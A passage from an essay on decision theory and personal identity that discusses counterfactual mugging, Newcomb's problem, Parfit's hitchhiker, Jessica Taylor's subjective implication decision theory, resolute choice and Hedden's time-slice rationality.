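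Many methods in reinforcement learning rely on Bellman's optimality equation, which equates the value of a situation under the best policy with the value of the best action available there. Bell and colleagues show that the equation fails in their version of Newcomb's problem. The best policy is to take only the closed box, which brings 10, but an agent with that policy would get 15 by taking both boxes just once. They also prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing whatever it rates highest, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that policy. In this problem, that means always taking both boxes.

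One response is to keep track of the outcomes that an observation has ruled out. Aryal and colleagues use an update rule that adds the expected return from those outcomes to a running total, called the offset, so that the agent's later judgements stay consistent with her earlier ones. In an ordinary problem, this total is the same whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't affect her choice. In counterfactual mugging, if calculated separately for each policy, it would be $500,000 for paying and $0 for refusing. An agent who included that total when comparing the policies after heads would pay. However, the rule comes from earlier work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents who judge policies by their worst case, and it reduces to ordinary updating when a single probability distribution covers everything the agent is unsure of. The offset also explains only how an agent could keep counting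 the million dollars, so it doesn't give a refuser a reason to count them.

### CDT and EDT over a lifetime

Philosophers usually compare CDT and EDT on single decisions. Everitt and colleagues extend both to an agent that acts many times in an environment that may contain information about it. They represent this information as a hidden state, which might be a parasite that affects the agent's tastes or a prediction someone has already made. The agent must estimate the hidden state to predict what it will observe next, and the extended theories differ over what evidence it may use.

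A follower of sequential CDT treats only her history as evidence about the hidden state. EDT has two sequential extensions. In the action-evidential version, the agent also treats the action she is about to take as evidence. In the policy-evidential version, she also treats everything she plans to do for the rest of her life as evidence. CDT doesn't split into these two versions because its followers evaluate a future action as though something outside the agent had set it, and such an action is not evidence about the hidden state.

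Agents who follow the two forms of EDT can choose differently. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and fond of cats. A woman can pay a doctor to test her for the parasite and remove it, or stay at home, where she may come across a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes that she would not stroke a kitten if she met one, takes this as evidence that she is healthy, and saves the fee. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw this conclusion before a kitten appears, so she sees the doctor.

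Everitt and colleagues also adapt Newcomb's problem. In one version, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both boxes. A follower of CDT signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. A follower of either form of EDT doesn't need the contract, because she will take only the closed box anyway. In another version, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. The follower of EDT refuses to look, even though looking is free, because she knows she would take both boxes after seeing what is inside.

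All three agents take their history as given, so after heads they refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, just as followers of CDT and EDT do when they face it as a single decision. Choosing a whole policy at the start doesn't change this. Everitt and colleagues consider whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rained. They conclude that she usually couldn't, because if it did rain she would have no reason to carry out the plan, and their theories allow only policies that remain best at every step. The same requirement rules out a plan to pay on heads. These agents are time consistent because they never plan to do what they will later reject. They still lack dynamic consistency in the sense that matters here, because the plan they can keep is worth $0 and the best plan ex ante is worth $499,995.

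### Replacing the prediction with a simulation

The predictor's method has so far been unspecified. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the woman on a computer. It shows the simulated woman a coin showing heads and asks her for $10. If she pays, the predictor gives the real woman $1,000,000. The real woman's payment now depends on an action that took place inside the computer, so the environment once again responds only to performed actions, not to what anyone would have done.

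But two instances can now make the same observation. If the coin lands heads, the real woman sees heads. If it lands tails, the simulated woman sees heads while the real one sees tails. Seeing heads therefore no longer shows that the coin landed heads, and the "one instance" assumption fails instead of the assumption about the environment.

The trouble reappears at a different step of the derivation, which assumed that every possible life has exactly one first observation, so each gain could be counted in only one place. On tails there are now two first observations, and the million dollars follows from both. If the woman counts it under each, she counts it twice. If she counts it only under the real woman's observation of tails, she again refuses to pay on heads. If she counts it under heads, where the decision is made, then both the $10 and the $1,000,000 depend on her choice, and paying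 is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10, as it was ex ante.

A closed individualist can object that the simulated woman is somebody else, or perhaps nobody, however closely she resembles the original. The formal model can't express that objection. A policy is a function from histories to actions, and the two women have the same history, so any policy gives them the same action. The model's "agent" is whatever follows the policy, which may include more than one person. The simulated woman won't receive the million dollars herself, so she has a selfish reason to pay only if she regards the real woman's winnings as her own.

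Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine when a redescription like this is possible. They suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation, because only a thing's behaviour or function should matter to whether she could be that thing. The redescription often works for imperfect predictors too. For example, a predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, then simulate the agent if it lands heads and guess at random if it lands tails. A further problem is what probability the agent should then assign to being the simulation.

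Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulated actions can exactly reproduce a prediction only if its dependence on the agent's policy is a polynomial with no negative coefficients. In their example, an agent's twin behaves as though she ran three simulations and followed the majority five times out of six. Simulations can approximate any continuous dependence as closely as one likes. They can't do this for a predictor who rewards only people who are certain to pay, because no finite number of trials could distinguish those people from people who pay all but once in a billion times. Cooper and colleagues show that when the dependence jumps in this way, sometimes no reasonable belief about being a simulation will reliably lead a follower of CDT to the best policy. So we can't always use simulations to replace the assumption about the environment with one about the number of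 instances.

### Where one agent ends and another begins

Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that research in AI and economics usually takes an agent's identity as given. Economists sometimes ask whether a household is one agent or several, but they leave most such questions to philosophers. In chess or poker, the rules settle who the players are. Designers of AI systems for wider use have to decide for themselves where one agent ends and another begins.

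His main example is a self-driving car that receives the same software updates as every other car of its make, based partly on data recorded by those cars. Thinking of each car as having its own separate AI is awkward. Yet a customer may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private, and may not buy one that doesn't. Designers can also draw the boundary between AIs differently for different purposes. They could let the cars pool all their data while each protects its own passengers, or limit what the cars share while having them protect everyone equally.

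Memory becomes a design choice as well. Researchers generally can't make human subjects forget particular facts, and it would often be wrong to try. Engineers can build anything from a system that immediately forgets everything to one that instantly shares all it knows among its parts. Conitzer suggests that we may think of two parts that share no information as two agents, and that we may also think of a single part as two agents if its memory is erased before it serves a new user. This is closer to Locke's view of persons than to animalism, since an animalist would expect the same individual to survive the erasure.

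Whether two cars count as one agent or two can affect how they should drive. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make that meet on the road and can each drive aggressively or defensively. Each owner does better if their own car is aggressive, whatever the other car does, but both owners do better if both cars are defensive than if both are aggressive. A designer who treats the cars as separate agents, each taking the other's behaviour as fixed, will make them aggressive. If she instead chooses one policy that both cars will follow, she will make them defensive, which each owner has a selfish reason to prefer.

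## Jessica Taylor's argument about counterfactual mugging

Jessica Taylor made her suggestion about closed individualism after testing her own decision theory on a series of problems. An agent who follows the theory cooperates with a twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but its answer in counterfactual mugging depends on when it decides. Taylor suspected that this dependence came from formally modeling an agent as having a single linear lifetime. This was a hunch, and the remedy she later tried has little to do with identity.

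### Starting from the agent

Taylor calls her starting point critical agentialism. She begins with an agent that observes, thinks and acts, assumes that it can really choose, and explains consequences and physics in terms of what it can do. Many decision theorists instead begin with the physical world, work out what would follow from each act, and count something as an agent if it picks acts for their consequences. "Critical" refers to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which a theory is a guess that people try to refute. An agent may believe claims it can't test, but Taylor relies on those it could in principle find false, because only these have a precise meaning from its point of view.

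"If I strike this match, it will light" is such a claim, since anyone holding the match can test it by striking the match. "I will take the $5 bill" can't be a law of the same kind, because the agent can make it false by taking something else.

The agent can also form testable beliefs about itself, such as that its thinking runs on some computer, C. This belief implies at least that the agent's observations and actions always match C's, whatever policy it adopts, so a single mismatch in C's records would refute it. Taylor words the belief as "I effectively run on C" because there may be more to running on a computer than matching it. She never says that the agent is C, or that it is the computation C carries out. One agent can run on several computers at once if they all match it, so her framework already relaxes the "one instance" assumption.

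Taylor argues that the agent still has a choice to make if C is deterministic, because it can't use C to foresee its own act. By the time it has simulated C up to the moment of decision, that moment has passed. One commenter objected that not knowing what you will do gives you only the illusion of freedom, and that an outside observer who can predict you has the truer view. Taylor thinks the observer merely has a different position, from which different things are already settled. Her decision rule depends only on the claim that an agent doesn't know what it will do until it decides.

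*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* similarly starts by calling for a theory in which an agent can have beliefs about herself as part of the physical world and never has to consider events she thinks are impossible.

### Choosing by implication

Taylor's rule is subjective implication decision theory. The agent works out what its beliefs imply will happen if it takes each option, then picks the option with the best result. For example, an agent offered a $5 bill or a $10 bill believes that taking the $10 bill will get it $10, so it takes that bill.

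The twin prisoner's dilemma is more complicated. The agent runs on computer C, and a second computer, C′, starts in the same state and works in the same way. The agent receives 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 11 | 1 |

Whatever her twin does, a follower of CDT gets 1 more by defecting, so she defects. Her twin does too, and each gets 1. Taylor's agent believes that C does whatever the agent does, and that C′ does whatever C does because the two computers receive the same observations until the rewards arrive. These beliefs rule out the payoffs of 11 and 0. Cooperating then implies 10 and defecting implies 1, so the agent cooperates. The follower of CDT imagines something outside C changing C's action while C′'s stays the same, whereas Taylor's agent considers what follows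 from "my action", which it believes both computers take.

David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking that box plus a visible $1,000. A predictor decides whether to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and in the standard statement of the problem it has been right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit this statement to Robert Nozick (1969) in *Functional Decision Theory*.

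A follower of EDT expects $990,000 from taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes only the opaque box. A follower of CDT takes both, because her choice can't change what is already in the opaque box and the second box always adds $1,000. The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million and the agent's own defection in place of taking the extra $1,000.

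In Taylor's version, the predictor makes no mistakes. The agent believes that the opaque box is full if and only if it will take that box alone, and it could refute this belief by taking only that box and finding it empty. Taking one box therefore implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so the agent takes one. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, neither choice implies either sum. Taylor admits that her rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. The obvious repair is to use the agent's probabilities conditional on each choice, as EDT does.

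She still considers her approach a major advance because the agent never has to imagine a logical fact being otherwise. In Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, an agent asks what would happen if the computation behind its choice had a different output. But the output of a computation is as fixed as the sum of two numbers, and it isn't clear what changing it would mean. Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory has the same problem, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning its main drawback compared with CDT.

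### Moving the prediction before the toss

In counterfactual mugging, Taylor first has to express the predictor's accuracy as a belief the agent can test. If the coin lands tails, the predictor pays according to what the agent would have done on heads. To find an error, the agent would have to compare a prediction made on tails with its own act on heads, but the two never occur in the same world.

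Taylor therefore has the predictor make its prediction before it tosses the coin, and hide the prediction from the agent if the coin lands heads. When it does land heads, there is now both a prediction and an act for it to match, so the agent can hold a testable belief that the prediction is the same as its choice in that case. Its only other beliefs are about the payoffs for heads and for tails.

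Once the agent has seen heads, these beliefs imply only that paying costs $10, so it refuses. If it instead chooses before the toss, it believes that the predictor will foresee its choice whichever way the coin lands. It then decides to pay, provided it gives heads and tails equal weight. Taylor points out that this is a dynamic inconsistency.

Moving the prediction helps an agent that decides early to reason about its choice, but it doesn't help an agent that waits. If the waiting agent sees tails, it never makes the relevant choice, and its belief about the predictor's accuracy applies only to heads, so its beliefs don't determine what the prediction should match.

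### What Taylor proposed

Taylor's proposal is only a few sentences long. Her "sense" is that the way to resolve the inconsistency is to consider theories of identity other than closed individualism. She thinks the usual model, in which an agent with a linear lifetime receives an observation and takes an action at each time step, may not fit counterfactual mugging well enough to give dynamic consistency. Taylor had earlier proved a theorem about agents without memory, and in her conclusion she adds memory to the description. There she also says, more firmly, that she believes it will be necessary to consider agents outside the closed-individualist paradigm. She had not yet explored the idea.

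Taylor doesn't say which theory of identity to adopt, though in the post that introduced critical agentialism she had mentioned empty and open individualism as worth considering. She also doesn't distinguish between several assumptions. The prediction violates the assumption that the world responds only to acts the agent performs, which a closed individualist has no special reason to defend.

Taylor's idea that one agent can run on several computers looks like a promising way to develop the suggestion, but if the predictor works by simulation, she would need a looser definition to treat C and the predictor's copy of C as one agent. When the coin lands tails, the copy sees heads while C itself sees tails. Taylor's definition requires matching observations, so no single agent effectively runs on both. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma meet this requirement because they see the same things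 until the end. A looser definition might require only that C and the copy would act alike if they saw the same things.

A different response is to change what counts as a decision problem. *Coherent care* argues for defining one from the standpoint of someone designing an agent rather than someone advising it. An adviser starts with what the agent believes at the moment of choice, which here includes that the coin landed heads. A designer can ask how the agent should behave across all the situations it might meet, and would presumably build one that pays. She could do this without deciding whether the agent that pays is the same subject as the one that would have won.

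### Evidential reasoning and blackmail

Taylor originally wrote that her theory differed from both EDT and CDT. A reader asked why, since its results matched EDT's in every case she had discussed. She agreed that the two were quite similar and corrected the text. The reader also asked what her agent would do in XOR blackmail, a standard case against EDT, and she said it would pay.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent worries that her house has termites, and an honest predictor who knows whether it does considers sending her a letter asking for money. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would show that she has no termites, but it can't affect whether she has them.

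*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a forerunner in which an artificial agent trades shares. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. Under the XOR rule, an agent that would refuse receives the demand only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. An agent that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is $100.2 million. But once the demand arrives, paying implies a loss of $100 million and refusing implies a loss of $150 million, so Taylor's agent pays.

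Defenders of EDT have ways to avoid bad advice when an act is merely a symptom of something unwelcome. For instance, an agent who has already noticed her urge to act learns nothing more from acting on it. But *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that such defences fail when the correlation is perfect, as it is here. It argues that the agent should refuse, because an optimal policy would not leave her open to this kind of extortion.

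Taylor's theory produces two conflicts between the best plan and the later act, in opposite directions. In counterfactual mugging, her agent would choose to pay before the toss but refuses afterwards. In XOR blackmail, it would plan in advance to refuse but pays once the demand arrives. A follower of CDT refuses the blackmailer at both times, because paying cannot prevent a scandal, and she needs no new theory of identity to do so. At least some of the dynamic inconsistency in Taylor's theory therefore comes from its evidential reasoning.

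### When an agent knows its own choice too soon

In a note added after writing the post, Taylor describes a further difficulty with the theory. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose an agent proves in advance that it will take the $5 bill. It can then prove "if I take the $10 bill, something terrible will happen", because it will not take the $10 bill. To avoid that outcome, it takes the $5 bill, just as it proved it would. Decision theorists call such "if" statements spurious counterfactuals.

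Taylor's remedy is for the agent to take any action that it has proved it will not take, a trick known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent's reasoning is sound, it can then never prove that it will not take an action. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a reader's reply to one of her later posts, attributes the difficulty to using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". That seems right, but it is awkward for Taylor because her theory relies on that substitution.

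### Taylor's later change of mind

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor returned to the inconsistency. She placed her theory under "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, there are only the agent's actual acts and its uncertainty beforehand about what they will be. She thought this view fitted most naturally with timeless decision theory, which she noted is dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging.

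Taylor's alternative was "policy-dependent source code". Suppose a robot learns that its program is A and then turns left. The robot later wonders what would have happened if it had turned right, but program A always turns left after those observations. Taylor answers that a robot that turned right would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked. What the robot sees then depends on its whole policy, including acts it has not yet taken. This breaks what Taylor calls linear interactive causality, the assumption that what you see up to a given time depends only on what you did before it. She found that updateless choice follows naturally once that assumption is dropped, and an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. She reached dynamic consistency by changing how the world may depend on the agent, without needing a different theory of who the agent is.

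A commenter objected that a world in which the robot has a different program might be very unlike the real one. For example, a robot might repeatedly choose between left, which has always given a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To consider going right, it must suppose that it has a program that would go right despite this experience. If some worlds that produce such programs offer enormous rewards, the robot may keep going right in case it is in one of them. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that a program that always picks the best option would pick the worse one. She acknowledged that she had not worked out the theory.

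She later modelled the choice between the two bills in linear logic, where using a premise uses it up, just as putting a dollar in a vending machine leaves you without the dollar. Taking either bill uses up the starting position, and the agent can learn what its program outputs only by acting. This moved her back towards counterfactual nonrealism, though she was still not confident in it. By her own account, that view leaves an agent dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging. She had also become more worried about policy-dependent source code, because it requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

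## Whether a later self is bound by an earlier self's preference

Parfit's hitchhiker is a problem similar to counterfactual mugging, but without the doubts about who the winner is. Those doubts could be blamed for the conflict in counterfactual mugging, where nobody both pays the $10 and receives the $1,000,000. The hitchhiker problem goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though decision theorists mostly use a later wording. The AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* takes that wording from the post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. A woman is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. He is entirely selfish and very good at reading faces. He will take her to town only if he expects her to give him $100 from a cash machine when they get there.

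Once she is in town, nothing she does can put her back in the desert, so paying only costs her $100. A follower of CDT knows in advance that she will reason this way. The driver can see this too and leaves her there, so she dies in the desert, as the AI Alignment Forum entry concludes. A follower of EDT does no better, because by the time she decides whether to pay, she already knows that she is safe.

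The driver needn't be a perfect predictor. Suppose the woman values her life at $1,000,000, and the driver is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers. A payer's expected value is *q* × $999,900 and a refuser's is (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, so payers do better whenever *q* is above about 0.500025.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the woman at the cash machine is, on any ordinary account of personal identity, the same person who was dying of thirst. She actually received the benefit herself, perhaps an hour ago, yet paying still looks like a pure loss. Being the same person therefore doesn't give her a reason to pay, and a closed individualist who thinks she should pay needs some further principle.

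The argument for dynamic consistency also fails for different reasons in the two cases. It relies on the assumption that an agent's plans don't affect how likely she is to make a given observation. The hitchhiker's plans do, because whether she ever sees the town depends on what she would do there. Counterfactual mugging meets this assumption, since the agent sees heads half the time whatever her policy, but her answer to heads affects what happens on tails. She also gets nothing in return for paying after heads, whereas a hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who would pay.

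Parfit discussed such cases while examining the self-interest theory, on which each person should do whatever is best for herself. Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* that Parfit thought people often do worse if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything, but didn't think this made the theory fail in its own terms. Its defenders can advise the woman in the desert to become someone who pays, if she knows how, and still regard the payment itself as a mistake.

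### Carrying out one's own plan

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier thought it could be rational to pay. McClennen compared two ways of planning when one expects one's preferences to change. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will later prefer and considers only plans that she will then be willing to carry out. In the desert, she sees that she won't want to pay in town, so she rules out accepting the lift and paying. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later carries it out because it is her plan, even though she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. The driver sees her resolve and takes her to town, where she pays.

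Resolute choice, unlike signing a contract or taking a pill that will make her pay, leaves the woman in town free to keep her money. McClennen claims that she has a reason not to keep it. He could point out that resolute people end up better off by their own standards than sophisticated ones. A refuser will answer that this recommends being resolute when the driver looks at her, but that by the time she reaches the cash machine, the plan has already got her the ride.

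Resolute choice does little to justify paying in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, because the woman made no plan before the coin toss that she could now carry out. A few people may once have resolved to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, and they could treat the payment as part of that resolution. Everyone else would need a different principle to justify following a plan they never made.

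Suppose instead that the predictor explained the game to the woman before the toss, and she resolved to pay. McClennen's view now supports paying. But Gauthier came to hold that a person should carry out a plan only if she still expects to do better than she would have without it. The hitchhiker in town passes this test because without the plan she would be dead, but the woman fails it after heads because without the plan she would have kept her $10. Gauthier used the test to defend keeping a promise that has brought its benefit and to reject carrying out a threat that has failed to deter. Paying after heads is more like carrying out the failed threat.

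### Hedden's time-slice rationality

Resolute choice gives a person's own past decisions an authority over her that a stranger's decisions don't have. Brian Hedden denies that they have this authority. His *Time-Slice Rationality* describes a physicist, Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who defend different interpretations don't, which suggests that people have to agree with their earlier selves but not with their colleagues. Hedden thinks the difference is that the physicists have different evidence from one another, while Frank has the same evidence all day.

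His thesis combines two claims. "Synchronicity" means that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times, though they can depend on those attitudes indirectly, for instance through her current memories. "Impartiality" means that she should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times just as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

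In one argument, Hedden imagines a teleporter that destroys a woman in New York and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. If the Los Angeles duplicate then learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her current evidence, without first deciding whether she is the woman from New York. Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs, does require us to decide this, because it sets a person's new probability for a claim equal to *her own* earlier probability for it, conditional on what she has just learned. Replacing identity with relation R would avoid the question of who is who, but Hedden doubts that the rule could be adapted to a relation that comes in degrees. He also asks why being R-related to someone should affect what it is reasonable to believe about, say, quantum mechanics.

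Hedden's other argument rests on a mild internalism, the view that rationality means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective. He takes that perspective to consist of a person's present mental state. He borrows an example from Frank Arntzenius in which a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. A traveller who crosses the mountains should be certain of her route on the way, but only 50% confident of it once she arrives, because she would have the same memories either way. Conditionalization would leave her certain, since she hasn't learned anything new about her route.

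Hedden's replacement for Conditionalization starts from the probabilities that it would be rational to have with no evidence. He thinks there is only one such set. At each moment, a person should adjust this set for all the evidence she then has. If she does this and never forgets anything, her beliefs will change just as Conditionalization requires, although she has no duty to agree with her past self.

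Hedden's thesis is distinct from empty individualism, though the two are easy to confuse. He explicitly avoids committing to the view that people are made up of temporal parts, and he says his thesis is also compatible with endurantism, on which the whole person is present at each moment. A closed individualist can therefore accept it. She would say that the woman in town is the woman from the desert, but that this gives her no special reason to do what she earlier wanted. An empty individualist could also reject the thesis, if he thought that the successive subjects in one body had duties to each other that strangers don't have.

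### The slice that has seen heads

*Time-Slice Rationality* is about belief, but Hedden (2017) applies the same idea to rationality in general in *Reasons without Persons*. On this view, the woman in counterfactual mugging decides after heads on her present evidence, which includes the result of the toss, so if she wants more money rather than less, she refuses to pay. Her earlier self would have wanted her to pay, but the two selves disagree much as two people might, and neither is irrational.

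Hedden also thinks a person should defer to anyone she takes to be better informed, including herself at another time. The slice that has seen heads knows everything the earlier slice knew, plus the result of the toss. If a reliable source had told the earlier slice that the coin would land heads, she too would have wanted to keep the $10. The later slice therefore has no reason to defer to the earlier one.

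The refusal to pay follows from Synchronicity and Impartiality only if we add the ordinary rule that a person judges her acts by what she now believes. A time-slice could instead choose the policy that does best by Hedden's starting probabilities, before any adjustment for evidence, and that policy tells her to pay. This method doesn't refer to what she believed or wanted at another time. Hedden's thesis rules out paying *because an earlier self would have wanted it*, but a defender of updateless choice may not need that reason.

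### Plans that cost a person money every time

A familiar objection to ignoring one's earlier self is that it makes one easy to exploit. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the racetrack will be wet, and a 75% chance that her horse will win if it is. But if she learns that the track is wet, she will put the horse's chances at only 65%. A bookmaker who knows this can exploit her by offering two bets now and a third if the track turns out to be wet.

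| | Dry track | Wet track, horse wins | Wet track, horse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, offered now | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2, offered now | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3, offered if the track is wet | Not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair to her when he offers it, so she will accept it if he adds a cent. Whatever happens, she loses $5, less the cent or two he added. David Lewis used an argument of this kind to defend Conditionalization, the rule that her change of mind violates.

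Hedden replies that the woman is in a prisoner's dilemma with herself. Each of her time-slices prefers to bet, whatever the other does, but both prefer neither betting to both betting. When two prisoners defect and end up worse off than if neither had, most philosophers blame the situation and don't call either prisoner irrational. Hedden says the same about the two slices, who care about the same woman's money but disagree about how to look after it. His opponents have to assume that a person's slices must do better than two prisoners, which is the point in dispute.

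Counterfactual mugging doesn't give his opponents a better case. The woman who goes from 50% confidence in heads to certainty has followed Conditionalization, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply to her. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, calls a sequence of acts "tragic" if the person would, at every point, have preferred some other sequence she could have performed. Refusing the predictor isn't tragic in this sense, because after the coin lands heads, the woman is glad she kept the $10.

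Some tragic sequences come from a change in values. In a case Hedden takes from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views will inherit $100,000 at sixty, by which time he expects to be right-wing. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to donate, whether or not he donates at the other, but both selves would rather keep the whole sum than make two gifts that cancel out.

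A man who gives to the left at twenty and to the right at sixty seems to have done something irrational, if only in performing the two acts together. Hedden answers that a person's options at any moment are the decisions she can make at that moment. A hiker who could cross a swollen river but doubts that she can isn't irrational to look for a bridge, so her options have to be things that she both can do and believes she can do. Only decisions reliably meet this condition. A sequence of acts that lasts until the man is sixty isn't among his options at twenty, because his later time-slices would have to cooperate. If he believes he can bind them, rationality requires him to decide to give to the left now and never to the right. If he believes he can't, both donations may be reasonable.

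On this account, a hitchhiker can make only rational decisions and still die in the desert. She can sincerely decide to pay, and she should if there is any chance that this will persuade the driver. But a driver who predicts well enough will also foresee that she would reconsider in town. Readers who find this intolerable have a reason to prefer resolute choice, though Hedden would say that they dislike her situation rather than the account.

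Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why such behaviour looks foolish if no rule forbids it, as when someone pays a nickel to swap her banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He thinks people want to be able to tell flattering but believable stories about their lives, and that we find a sequence of choices irrational when the person missed a chance to hide something unflattering. If he is right, the impression that a refuser has betrayed her earlier self is weak evidence that she has broken a rule.

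### Podgorski's reply

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Abelard Podgorski (2016) says he thinks Hedden's arguments overlook rules about what people do *over* time. He compares the mistake to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow in flight occupies one place at each instant, but it doesn't follow that the arrow never moves. Similarly, even if a person's present mental state settles what she ought to believe at each instant, there could still be rules for reasoning, which takes time. For example, nobody can disobey a policeman's order of "Don't move!" at a single instant, because moving takes time.

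In one of Podgorski's examples, a friend called Minnie promises to come to a party. She always breaks her promises, except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month, which she keeps out of superstition. Today is the thirteenth, so the host starts to conclude that she will come, but he forgets the date at the very moment he forms the belief. The evidence he then has suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks the host's belief is still rational, because he could respond only to the evidence he had while he was reasoning.

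In Podgorski's other main example, a woman starts to reason well from her evidence, but lightning interrupts her halfway. Another bolt leaves a second woman in the state the first would have reached, and she completes the thought. Together, their momentary states match those of one person who reasoned well throughout, but neither woman formed her belief in response to the evidence.

Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds these cases unconvincing, though he accepts that there may be rules for reasoning. He treats such rules as derivative, so that a way of reasoning is rational only insofar as it tends to lead people to the attitudes they ought to have at each moment. That seems a fair answer to the case of Minnie, where reasoning well usually produces the right belief. It answers the lightning case less well, because the second woman may have the right belief without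 having reasoned her way to it.

Podgorski writes about belief, but someone could extend his view to plans. Perhaps deciding to pay, keeping that decision and acting on it form a single process that we can judge as a whole. This might count against a hitchhiker who decided to pay and then refused. It doesn't count against a woman who refuses in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, where no such process began before the toss. She reasons only after the coin lands heads, and she can refuse without making a mistake in that reasoning.

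### How much a present self must care about later ones

So far, both slices have wanted the same woman to have more money. Perhaps a slice needn't care that much about her future. In 1982, Parfit argued against what he calls Classical Prudence, the view that a rational person must be equally concerned about every part of her future. His argument starts from his reductionism about identity. Many of the psychological connections between a person now and the same person later weaken over the years. When an important relation holds to a lesser degree, he adds, it isn't irrational to think it less important. People accept this about friendship. So it may not be irrational for a young man to care less about his old age and save too little for it.

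A defender of prudence can reply that every part of his future is equally *his*. Parfit agrees, but thinks this is trivial if reductionism is true. All a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including, through common descent, the birds outside his window, yet he may leave more money to his children than to his cousins. Anyone who believes that identity is a further, all-or-nothing fact can reject the comparison, and Parfit doesn't try to persuade them here. He claims only that caring less about one's old age is rationally permissible. He still thinks neglecting it is open to criticism, and suggests that we might come to call it immoral instead of irrational.

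None of this explains the conflict in counterfactual mugging. Parfit's discount applies to weaker connections rather than to time itself, and he says that the connections over five minutes aren't significantly closer than those over five days. After the toss, the woman is still closely connected to her earlier self. Even a steep discount wouldn't change either judgement. If she counts everything that happens after today at a tenth of its value, paying is worth about $50,000 before the toss and −$1 after heads.

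The result changes only if the discount is total. Joseph Butler thought that on Locke's account of identity, we have no stake now in what happens to us tomorrow. Richard Swinburne, who like Butler believed that identity involves a further fact beyond continuity, said that continuity alone has no value. Parfit thinks both claims are too strong. He argues that continuity seems trivial to people who compare it with the further fact, but that it might matter most if there is no such fact. He also says that without continuity of memory and intention, nobody could plan or even think.

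A slice that cared only about itself would have no reason to give anything up for a later benefit. In the desert, it might want its thirst to stop, but a rescue would come too late to help it. Before the toss, such a slice wouldn't care about the $1,000,000, because other slices would spend it. A slice after heads wouldn't care about the $10 either, for the same reason, unless it enjoyed holding the note.

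| Whose gains the slice counts | Before the toss | After heads |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, at that moment | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Its own and those of later slices that may still exist, given what it knows | Prefers paying | Prefers refusing |
| Those of later slices in both outcomes, at the original odds | Prefers paying | Prefers paying |

A slice that cares only about itself thus avoids the conflict only because it has no interest in the money. An empty individualist who wants a woman to save for her retirement has to let each slice care about later ones, and then the two judgements conflict just as they do for a closed individualist. The bottom row removes the conflict by changing the beneficiary, which empty individualism does not require.

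### Giving weight to past and future selves

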